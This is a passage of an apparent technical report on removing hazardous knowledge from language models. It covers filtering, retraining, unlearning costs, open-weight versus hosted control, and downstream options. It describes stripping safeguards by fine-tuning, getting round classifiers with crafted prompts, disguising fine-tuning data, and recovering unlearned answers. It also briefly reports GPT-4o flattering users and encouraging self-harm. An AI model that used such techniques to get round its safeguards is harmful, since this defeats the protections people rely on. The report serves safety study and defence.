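If a lab is about to train a new model anyway, filtering the training data adds only the compute to run the filter and the loss of any useful knowledge removed with the target material. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the filter added 0.83% to the FLOPs. If only the part of the filter's compute that depends on the amount of text is scaled up, filtering 32 trillion tokens would take about 0.05% of the FLOPs used to train Mistral Large 4.

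At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, filtering 32 trillion tokens would take about 170,000 H100-hours, or 2.4% of the training run's machine time. That would cost between $340,000 and $670,000 at $2 to $4 an hour. The decision to filter is still easy for a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on training.

A developer who has never built a filter will also have costs beyond a single training run, so the price of that run is a poor guide to the cost of the whole project. O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining through a contract worth $476,000. Training the models they released took the equivalent of roughly 4.4 full runs, or 68,000 H100-hours, which would cost $136,000 to $273,000 at the prices assumed here. The rest of the money may have gone on trial runs or a higher hourly price.

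Retraining a model that is already in use takes much more additional compute, because the lab would not otherwise have trained it again. The lab also has to repeat post-training, since its effects can't simply be carried over from the old weights. It can reuse its example answers, human judgements and training tasks, but it has to run the training again.

This stage was substantial for Mistral Large 4. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* describes three weeks of training between the preview and the release of the weights, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Over that period, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 28% to 41%. If Mistral used all 3,800 chips throughout, the three weeks took 1.9 million chip-hours, about a third as many as the original run, but it may have used far fewer chips. The *Deep Ignorance*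 models had no separate instruction training, so their low total doesn't include this stage.

After post-training, the lab has to repeat its safety tests and check that products built on the old model still work. These tasks take little compute compared with pretraining but can take weeks of staff time. Unlearning has an advantage because it changes the finished model and keeps most of the post-training, though the lab should still test the result.

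Retraining also delays other work. The *Deep Ignorance* run took about five days on 128 H100s, so repeating it is mostly a matter of money. Repeating Mistral's run would occupy the same cluster for another two months, when the company could be using it to train a successor. The frontier run would take nearly five months on 100,000 H100s, and by then the lab might be ready to replace the model anyway. Retraining a current frontier model makes sense only if the removal is important enough to delay the next model and the lab can restrict or withdraw the old one in the meantime.

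Saved checkpoints, copies of the weights from earlier in training, can make retraining cheaper when the unwanted material appears only late in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the earlier web text also contained hazardous biology. If that material had been only in the last 50 billion tokens, O'Brien and colleagues could have gone back to the checkpoint before them and repeated only the last 9% of training, at a cost of $3,000 to $6,000. A developer who expects removal requests for a particular licensed collection could put it near the end of training.

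Whether a lab should distil also depends on its plans. The 80 to 107% figure applies to a lab that distils only to remove knowledge, while a lab that was going to distil anyway needs extra compute only for the unlearning step. A lab that knows it will need several versions of a model can also save compute by planning for them before pretraining. GRAM, for example, produced the equivalent of five filtered models in one run.

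### Memory

The calculations for unlearning in Mistral Large 4 would cost $1, as the table shows, and take one H100 about 20 minutes. Not everyone who can afford that could do it, though, because the model is too large to fit on any single processor.

FLOPs depend on active parameters, while memory depends on all of them. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model has 128 experts and uses four of them, plus one shared expert, at each step. Different tokens go to different experts, so all of them have to be available.

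Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For each parameter, a common setup with the Adam optimiser stores a two-byte weight, a two-byte gradient, a more precise four-byte copy of the weight, and two four-byte running averages. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, before counting the intermediate results for the text in the current batch.

The table applies this to Mistral Large 4, the *Deep Ignorance* model and four Chinese open-weight models, whose parameter counts come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

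| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOPs per training token | Memory to train all weights | H100s needed to hold that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | 0.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.11 TB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 5.1 TB | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 8.8 TB | 111 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 12.0 TB | 151 |
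| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 16.8 TB | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 44.8 TB | 560 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes only 2.3 times as many FLOPs per token as the *Deep Ignorance* model but about 80 times as much memory. A small fine-tuner that budgets only in FLOPs would therefore badly misjudge which of these models it can change.

Running the models is much easier. According to Lautier, the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4, which stores each weight in about half a byte, takes up 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 processors. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gives four to eight processors for the 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Others have compressed the weights further, to between 233 and 378 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large desktop Mac. Lautier found no public measurements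 of how much quality the model loses as a result.

Suppose a hospital owns a server with eight B200s, each with 192 gigabytes of memory. It can run Mistral Large 4 comfortably, but it would need eleven such servers to train all the weights in the usual way. It could instead rent 210 H100s for a day for $10,000 to $20,000, which many hospitals could afford. But the processors need fast connections between them, someone has to know how to split a mixture-of-experts model across them, and a provider may not rent out a cluster of that size for one day. For a small organisation, these are bigger obstacles than the rental price.

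Some methods need less memory. A simpler optimiser that keeps only the weights and gradients would need 4.2 terabytes, which would fit on three of the hospital's servers. The hospital could also change only some layers. With RMU, for example, it could train 5% of the weights and store the rest in 8-bit form, which would take about 1.8 terabytes, slightly more than one server holds. Adapters need even less because the base weights stay fixed. These options all save memory by changing the model less thoroughly or using a cruder optimiser, and changing few weights is unlikely to protect against relearning better than changing them all.

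UNDO allows fewer shortcuts because it damages every weight and must then repair them all. It also needs the teacher, which adds another 2.1 terabytes for Mistral Large 4 at 16-bit precision, or about 0.6 terabytes if the developer uses the compressed version. Nobody seems to have tested whether compressing the teacher makes the student worse.

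## What control over the weights decides

A developer who retrains a model still has to get the new version to the people who use the old one. A lab that hosts the model can replace it on its own servers. A developer who has published the weights can only release a new version and hope that people download it.

The table compares what each can do on finding hazardous knowledge in a model that people already use.

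| Action | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | For all users at once | Only for people who download the new version |
| Restrict fine-tuning | Yes, by screening the data or closing the service | No |
| Add classifiers that block requests or answers | Yes, and users can't remove them | Only as an extra that users can switch off |
| Limit the knowledge to vetted users | Yes | Not for the version already published |
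| Filter the training data | For the next model | For the next model, while old copies keep the knowledge |

### How quickly a host can act

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. Four months later, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with the release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw.

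A host can fix a fault that came from an update by going back to an earlier version. Hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so earlier versions have it too, and the host needs a model with the knowledge removed. Unlearning is the fastest way to get one. Hosts often let business customers stay on older versions so that the customers' products don't change unexpectedly. A host that wants the knowledge gone has to retire those versions too, and its contracts may require notice.

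While it works on a better model, the host can screen requests and answers with classifiers and limit some uses to vetted customers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes the drawbacks of both. Classifiers and trained refusals leave the knowledge in the model, users can get around them with carefully written prompts, and the developer has to retune them for every release. Vetting usually applies to a whole account and a whole model, so a customer gets either everything the model knows or a weaker model. But the host can keep repairing these weaknesses, for example by updating the classifier for all users when someone finds a prompt that gets through.

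O'Brien and colleagues think suppression could plausibly work only where people use a model through interfaces that the developer monitors. If the host also sells fine-tuning, some customers may disguise harmful training data to get past its checks. The host can run relearning tests on the service before opening it and inspect customers' fine-tuned models afterward. If the checks aren't good enough, it can stop offering fine-tuning for that model.

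The host's position also depends on keeping the weights secret. Someone who steals them gets all the knowledge that unlearning left behind, without the classifiers. A model trained on filtered data would be less useful to a thief, which is a good reason for a lab to filter the data for its next model even if its present safeguards work well.

### What labs disclose about filtering

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether labs filter the training data for their next model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published one experiment in some detail. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data.

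They tested several classifiers on documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. They compared the classifiers by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most harmful documents and flags few harmless ones. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document gave the best score, 0.96, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

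The ranking did not hold in pretraining. When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, the filter slightly increased the trained model's score on CBRN questions, so they used the small classifier alone. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. Developers who choose a filter by its classifier score risk choosing the wrong one, because they can only see its effect on a model by training one.

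The chosen filter lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the margin when the model could see the answer options, though the question sets differ. Chen and colleagues also had little knowledge to remove, since their unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing.

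The researchers describe the model only as medium-sized and do not give the share of the data they removed. They left resistance to fine-tuning to future work, so the experiment does not show whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning published weights. They also do not say whether Anthropic trains its products on data filtered this way.

Documents about the products themselves give less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company used its moderation tool and safety classifiers to filter out several kinds of material, including CBRN. OpenAI published a summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on a standard EU form. It ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text and described the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". That description doesn't show whether the filter removed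 hazardous biology or only spam.

Anthropic also says little about its training data. The "Training data and process" section of its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is less than a page long, and its Transparency Hub describes the pretraining data of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as "large, diverse datasets". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's relative weakness in cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic "avoiding relevant training". Even if that is right, Anthropic may have left such tasks out of post-training rather than filtered the pretraining data.

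Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large labs "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". Customers can't find out by testing, because a full relearning test requires the weights, and a classifier in front of the model may block questions that would show what knowledge it contains. Whether a lab has done it may matter little for everyday protection, but it would matter a great deal if someone stole the weights or the lab later decided to publish them.

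### What changes on the day of release

A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time but can never make published weights private again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models and notes that a corrected version helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

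Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to answer questions from farmers. A year later, the original developer publishes a new version trained on filtered data. The company's model is still based on the old weights and has whatever hazardous knowledge they contained. To benefit from the filtering, the company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version and test the product again. Someone who wants the hazardous knowledge will keep the old version, so the correction mainly reaches careful users, who were the least likely to misuse the model.

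Few people have the hardware to fine-tune a very large model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider what the most capable attacker could do to it, even if such attackers are rare.

The period before release is therefore much more important. Developers have to filter the data before pretraining, so they must decide to do it months before anyone knows how capable the model will be. They can apply unlearning later, but it protects poorly once attackers can fine-tune the model. A developer who discovers dangerous knowledge just before release can retrain, keep the model hosted, or publish the weights and accept the risk.

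Some developers host a model before publishing its weights, which gives them time to find problems. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Because of the model's dual-use risks, vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings before others got access through Z.AI's interface. Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

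Such a delay is rarely long enough for retraining. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 three weeks after its preview, but the main training run took two months. If testers had found hazardous biological knowledge during those weeks, Mistral would have had to postpone the release well beyond its plan to remove it properly. Staging a release is most useful to a developer who is prepared to cancel or postpone it.

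### gpt-oss and the study of its biology data

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once the models were released, attackers could fine-tune them and OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI reports filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The data contained trillions of tokens, but OpenAI does not report what share it removed.

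Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss. To see whether this made a difference, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model trained without this reduction. The two performed about equally well on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the missing data mattered. After they trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, the two models' biology scores were similar.

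*Open Technical Problems* cites this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, which is a stronger conclusion than the comparison supports. It tested the effect of halving some datasets, which leaves a great deal to learn from. O4-mini may well have had the same CBRN filter, since OpenAI already used it for GPT-4o, and if so, the comparison couldn't detect the filter's effect at all. The models may also differ in size and in the rest of their training. The study is still useful evidence that cutting biology data by half achieves little. Wallace and colleagues suggest a more reassuring implication, that attackers may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

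Most of the study concerned what an attacker could do with the published weights. The researchers assumed a skilled team with a computing budget of at least a million dollars that could not train a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained it on biology problems, including the WMDP questions, and taught it to use a web browser more effectively.

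The fine-tuned gpt-oss did slightly better than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of Wallace and colleagues' biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models in the same way, so they may have overstated gpt-oss's lead. They concluded that releasing the weights would add little to what was already available, and OpenAI released them.

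This is a better test than checking whether the released model refuses, and the decision seems reasonable given the evidence at the time. But the test used the training methods and browsing tools of 2025, and the weights will still be available to people with better methods and tools. OpenAI could have revisited a similar decision about a hosted model every few months.

OpenAI could easily afford to retrain gpt-oss-120b with a stricter filter. The original training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4 to $8 million at the prices assumed earlier. Retraining would give new users a safer model but would not change any existing copy.

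### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The clearest example of a problem that came to light after release involves Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that the company Runway published in October 2022. Its developers had trained it on part of LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

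LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it down and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Around the same time, Runway deleted its copy of the model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Neither step changed the copies people already had. Other users put the model back online, including on Hugging Face, and the many models fine-tuned from it continued to work.

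Stability AI, which had worked on earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, released version 2.0 in November 2022 after filtering adult images out of its training data more thoroughly than before. Many users complained about the results and stayed with version 1.5. The new filter could affect only people who used 2.0, and some users chose 1.5 because it lacked that filter.

Removing the abuse images from the training data would have been right in any case, but it might not have removed the capability, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. According to *Open Technical Problems*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Preventing this would probably take a much broader filter than a list of known illegal images, and the developer would have to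 apply it before release.

### What developers of open-weight models report

*Open Technical Problems* includes a survey of the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The survey records how much space each developer gave to five kinds of safeguard. The table shows the results for two of those safeguards.

| Model | Filtering or selecting data for safety | Tests in which testers tamper with the model |
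|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | A section | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano (Nvidia) | A paragraph | None |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | None |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences | None |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | One to three sentences | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA 8B, GLM-4.5 | None | None |

None of the ten reports mentions training for tamper resistance. The survey measures disclosure, so it may miss developers that filter data without writing about it. It could also overstate how much some developers filter pretraining data, because several of the passages on data concern later stages of training. An engineer choosing between these models would learn almost nothing from the reports about which ones lack hazardous knowledge of biology.

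Newer models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, have since overtaken those in the survey, and practice may have improved. Z.AI, at least, now discusses the problem more openly. Its report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards, but a year later the company released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

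Z.AI wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework adapts an earlier one for frontier models, in which many measures relied on the developer being able to monitor users and withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues checked each stage of risk management for measures that fail after release.

One recommendation is to judge a model by where people will deploy it, who might misuse it, what it can do after a capable attacker has modified it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under this approach, a release is unacceptable if the first three factors create more risk than society could withstand. Publishing weights increases the risk from deployment and misuse, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish.

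The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, even modified versions pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should stage the release or restrict access, for example by offering the model through an interface while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend measures for others to take, because the developer can't reverse the release.

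They call filtering one of the most durable defences because a user can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Fine-tuning can still teach the capability, and a search tool can supply the missing information, so their advice to combine several defences is sound.

The framework's main weakness is that it relies on overall judgement to combine the four considerations. Two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones, and the one with more to gain from publishing may be more likely to choose green. The framework also asks for lighter checks when a model is well below the best closed models. As the best models improve, a developer could use light checks to publish a model that would have called for the strictest ones two years earlier. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review whether small increases in risk have added up over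 successive releases.

### Keeping some control after release

*Open Technical Problems* lists 16 unsolved problems, covering training data, tamper resistance, testing, staged release, and tracing models after release. Several concern whether a developer could share a model widely without giving up all control.

A developer could split the model, letting users run most of its layers on their own computers and keeping the rest on a server. If the developer later finds hazardous knowledge, it can stop serving its part. But the two parts have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Researchers don't yet know how the difficulty of reconstructing them depends on the size of the model or the number of layers withheld.

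Two other approaches would let people hold the weights but limit how they could use them. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure processors, which many users don't have. With homomorphic encryption, users run an encrypted model on inputs that only the developer can encrypt, so the developer can refuse to encrypt an input. Current homomorphic encryption systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a modern language model. *Open Technical Problems* treats all three approaches as possible steps towards a full release, since none of them lets users run the whole model independently.

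After a full release, tracing could find the descendants of a faulty model so that the developer could warn the people who run them. Existing methods compare models in pairs, so covering a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. They also struggle with models merged or distilled from others. Even with a perfect trace, the developer would still have to ask the people running the descendants to remove the knowledge.

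Other work aims to let a developer prove that it left certain data out of training without revealing the data it used. That could answer the doubts about what labs filter, but the proofs currently take far too much computing for models with billions of parameters, so anyone without access to the data has to trust the developer's claims about filtering.

### Developers who also publish their data

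Most models that people call open source come with weights but no training data. A few developers publish both, including EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models. Publishing the data as well lets other people do things that otherwise only the developer could, but it doesn't give the developer any more control over old copies.

With the training data, an outsider can search for a particular document, filter out a subject and retrain. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, the formula from the previous section gives about 800,000 H100-hours, or $1.6 to $3.2 million. A government laboratory or a group of universities could pay for that. The outsider could also use UNDO with the original training text, which Lee and colleagues didn't have for Gemma.

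Publishing the data also helps people find problems in it. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had made it public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can search the data behind gpt-oss in the same way. If a private dataset had a similar problem, only the developer might know, and even the developer might not.

However, published data is as hard to withdraw as published weights. If the corpus contains hazardous papers or private records, anyone can copy them, and people who saved the old version of a list like LAION-5B still have it. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the filtered corpus and withholding the documents the filter removed, since these would make an excellent fine-tuning set for an attacker. Outsiders could then check what the model learned from, but not whether the filter had removed too much.

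### Whether openness is worth the lost control

Hosting a model looks better than publishing its weights if the only concern is removing knowledge. But Tse and colleagues list many benefits of published weights, and cite the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the view that these may outweigh the added risk. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings, hospitals can process records without sending them to another company, and developers can adapt a model to languages that large labs neglect.

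Research on removal has also depended on open weights. Most of the unlearning experiments in earlier sections used models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Independent researchers needed access to the weights to show that a few steps of fine-tuning undo many of the unlearning methods. Without that finding, hosts might have trusted those methods more.

The host's power to replace a model for everyone also has a drawback for users. A vaccine laboratory may rely on knowledge that the host decides to remove, and may have no say in the decision. With an open-weight model, the laboratory could keep the version that works, because the developer can't change copies that users already have, even to correct a mistake.

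The danger a release adds depends on what people can already get. If several open models contain as much hazardous biology, withholding another one protects few people, and filtering it mainly avoids making things worse. This argument was a large part of OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss. It is sound for a single release, but every developer can use it, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. It is weakest for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability.

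Most models are nowhere near that level, and for them the benefits of publishing the weights probably outweigh the lost control. If a model might be near it, the developer has more to lose by publishing too early than by waiting. The developer can host the model while testing what attackers could do with the weights, and if the results are bad, it can instead publish a successor trained on filtered data. Waiting delays the benefits for researchers and small companies, but the developer can end the delay at any time.

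## What downstream fine-tuners and deployers can do

A company that builds on someone else's model should first find out where the model learned the unwanted knowledge. If it came from the company's own fine-tuning data, the company can remove it completely by retraining, at low cost. If it came from pretraining, the company can't filter that data or repeat the training, and its remaining options are weaker.

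The simplest way to tell where the knowledge came from is to prompt the base model without the company's fine-tuning. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on customer service emails, and the model then states a customer's home address. If the base model can't produce the address under several wordings, the emails almost certainly supplied it. Some base models only continue text, so the bank should also try giving the model the start of a sentence to finish. If the customer is a well-known politician, the base model may have learned the address too, and the bank then has two removals to make. The product may also have looked the address up in a document store when it answered, in which case the address may not be in any weights.

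### Starting again from the base model

Most small teams fine-tune by training an adapter, which leaves the base weights unchanged. To remove a record, the team discards the adapter, deletes the record from its fine-tuning data and trains a new adapter on the base model. The new adapter is never trained on the record, so this is retraining in the strict sense, at least for the fine-tuning data. A team that changed all the weights can also retrain without the record if it still has the original base model.

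Training an adapter takes about 4 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, because the program doesn't compute updates for the frozen weights. A hospital that trains an adapter for a 6.9-billion-parameter model with three passes over 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each would need 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about 35 minutes on one H100, which costs a dollar or two. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can also start again by deleting the fine-tuned model and the uploaded file and paying for a new run, though they have to trust the provider to delete both.

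The team also has to find every copy of the old adapter, including saved checkpoints and versions merged into the base weights. If the team used the old model to write training examples, those examples may also contain the record.

Even perfect retraining can leak information about the data that remain. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские исследователи учат ИИ-модели аккуратно "забывать" информацию* describes an attack studied by researchers at Tel Aviv University and American colleagues. An attacker contributes data to a model, asks for their deletion and compares the model's answers before and after. The change can reveal confidential information about other people's data. The risk is greatest for models that keep learning from their users, and much lower for a hospital that trains only on its own letters.

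### Training in shards

Retraining from the base becomes a burden when each run is long and deletion requests keep arriving. Bourtoule and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with SISA, a way of training that limits how much of a model any one record can affect. Oualha (2025), in *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*, describes its four steps:

- Sharding divides the training data into separate parts, called shards.
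- Isolation means training a separate sub-model on each shard.
- Slicing divides each shard further. The program adds the slices one at a time and saves the sub-model's weights along the way.
- Aggregation combines the sub-models' answers, for example by majority vote.

Each sub-model can be an adapter on the same base model. Suppose the hospital splits its letters into ten equal shards and trains an adapter on each. When a patient asks for a letter to be deleted, the hospital retrains the one adapter that learned from it, which takes about a tenth of the work of retraining all ten. Dividing the shards into slices can reduce the work further. If each shard has five slices, the hospital trains on each slice once, in order, and the letter is in the fourth, it can resume from the weights saved after the third. It then trains on only the last two slices, without the letter, which takes about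 4% of the work of a full run.

These savings shrink when requests arrive together. If m deleted records are spread at random over S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^m)

With ten shards, five deletions affect about four shards and twenty affect almost nine. A single request can also affect several shards if the patient's letters are spread across them, so the hospital should put all of a patient's letters in the same shard and record which one it is.

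Sharding also has drawbacks even when nobody asks for a deletion. Each adapter learns from only 2,000 letters, so it may see too few cases of a rare disease to learn much about it. Majority voting works for a model that sorts letters into categories, but not for one that writes letters. A writing model could average the ten adapters' probabilities for each token, which takes about ten times the computing, or average the adapters' weights into one adapter, which runs at normal speed but may lose quality. Deletion is still exact with either method, since none of the ten adapters has seen the deleted letter. A third option is to give each department its own shard and send each question to one adapter.

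Sharding would save this hospital about half an hour of processor time per deletion but make the product slower or worse, so the hospital should retrain instead. Sharding makes more sense for fine-tuning runs that take thousands of processor-hours. The team has to plan for it before training, although a fine-tuner who didn't can still split the data and train once more from the base model.

Oualha's survey also covers "amnesic unlearning", in which the program saves every update to the weights, notes which records were in each batch, and later subtracts the updates from batches that contained the record. This needs a lot of storage, according to the survey. Adapters need much less, because an update to 20 million adapter weights takes about 40 megabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 14 gigabytes for all the weights of the hospital's model. The survey classes the method as exact,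 which seems too generous, because every later update started from weights that the record had already changed, and subtracting the early updates doesn't correct the later ones.

### When the knowledge came with the base model

A fine-tuner who has the weights can apply unlearning to their own copy, using sample texts in place of the original training data, which they lack. They would use the same unlearning objectives as any developer, and further training could likewise bring the removed knowledge back. Unlike the original developer, though, the fine-tuner knows exactly what the model has to do. They can put examples of that work in the retain set, and a loss of ability elsewhere may not matter.

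Fine-tuning a model after unlearning can bring back the removed knowledge, even when the fine-tuning texts are only loosely related to it, as Hu, Fu and colleagues found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025). Unlearning last avoids this but can damage what the fine-tuner has just taught the model, so the fine-tuner should then test both the removal and the new abilities.

Fine-tuners and deployers can download models that have already been through unlearning, but these may still contain the knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on a study of 23 such models by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The models' accuracy on the 1,987 WMDP questions about computer security had dropped towards chance, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities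 that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

They also looked at how the models concealed the answers. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about computer security than before, adding noise that obscured the calculation. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons recovered the lost answers, whereas restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. The study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, so it is better evidence of what the weights contain than of how dangerous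 the models are, but it is still a good reason not to trust the label on a downloaded model.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether an attacker given some of the facts that unlearning should have removed could recover the others. A fine-tuner can run a similar test on their own treated model by training it on half of the target facts and asking about the other half. Feng and colleagues warn that the test can itself teach the model, so the fine-tuner should also run it on a model that never had the knowledge. The base model can serve as this comparison for facts from the fine-tuning data, but the fine-tuner rarely has a comparable model for knowledge from pretraining.

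Distilling a new model is possible for a fine-tuner with enough compute, and most don't have it.

The remaining option is to switch to a base model whose developer filtered the training data. This gives a small company the benefit of a pretraining run it could never pay for, but there are few such models to choose from. The *Deep Ignorance* models lack a lot of hazardous biology knowledge but are too weak for most products, and developers of stronger models say little about what their filters removed. These filters all target hazards, so a company that wants a model without knowledge of a particular novel or person will probably find none, unless it can use something like CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed pictures.

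Switching also requires the company to train a new adapter, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained on. A company with ten shards has to train ten adapters. The computing is usually cheap, as in the hospital's case, but rewriting prompts and testing the product again may take weeks.

### When the base model is updated

Developers often replace their models, and the new version still contains the knowledge that the fine-tuner removed from the old one. Applying the same weight changes to the new version doesn't work reliably. It might work if the two versions are very similar, but the fine-tuner would have to test the result as thoroughly as if they had removed the knowledge from scratch.

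Repeating the unlearning is safer, and the settings may need another search, because Yu and colleagues found that unlearning's effects depend on a model's earlier training. For a small model, even several trial runs cost only a few dollars, but checking each result takes time. The fine-tuner should therefore keep the forget set, the retain set and the test questions together and treat them as part of the product.

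Staying on the old version avoids repeating the work but gives up the new version's improvements and security fixes. A fine-tuner who expects frequent updates may do better over several years with a filtered base model, even a slightly weaker one, if the developer also filters each new version.

Customers of a hosted model have a similar problem, but no access to the weights. An instruction that stopped the old version from revealing the knowledge may fail on the new one. Customers should ask the provider to keep them on a fixed version where possible, and rerun their tests before moving to a new one.

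### Instructions and learned prompts

A deployer without the weights can change only the system around the model. The deployer usually starts by instructing the model, before each user's message, not to discuss a subject. This changes the model's predictions for that conversation but not its weights.

In in-context unlearning (ICUL), the deployer adds examples to the prompt, some with correct answers to questions the model should still answer and one with a wrong answer to the question it should not. The model then tends to continue the pattern. ICUL works through an ordinary interface, but the relevant facts have to fit in the prompt, and the deployer has to know the question in advance to include it.

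SPUL (soft prompting for unlearning) replaces the written examples with a short series of vectors that the model processes like words. Training adjusts the vectors so that the model stops giving the unwanted answers but keeps giving the others. The weights don't change, but training requires calculating how each vector affects the output, which ordinarily requires access to the weights. A customer of a hosted model can therefore use SPUL only if the provider offers this kind of training.

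*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how plain instructions affect Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 62.5% to 52.6% in biology and from 41.8% to 41.0% in computer security. Accuracy on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 54.6% to 44.3%. The instructions therefore lowered accuracy on general questions as much as on hazardous ones. Zephyr is old and small, and current models follow instructions far better. But in the *DUET* experiment on *Harry Potter*, instructions achieved little when a user could tell the model to ignore them.

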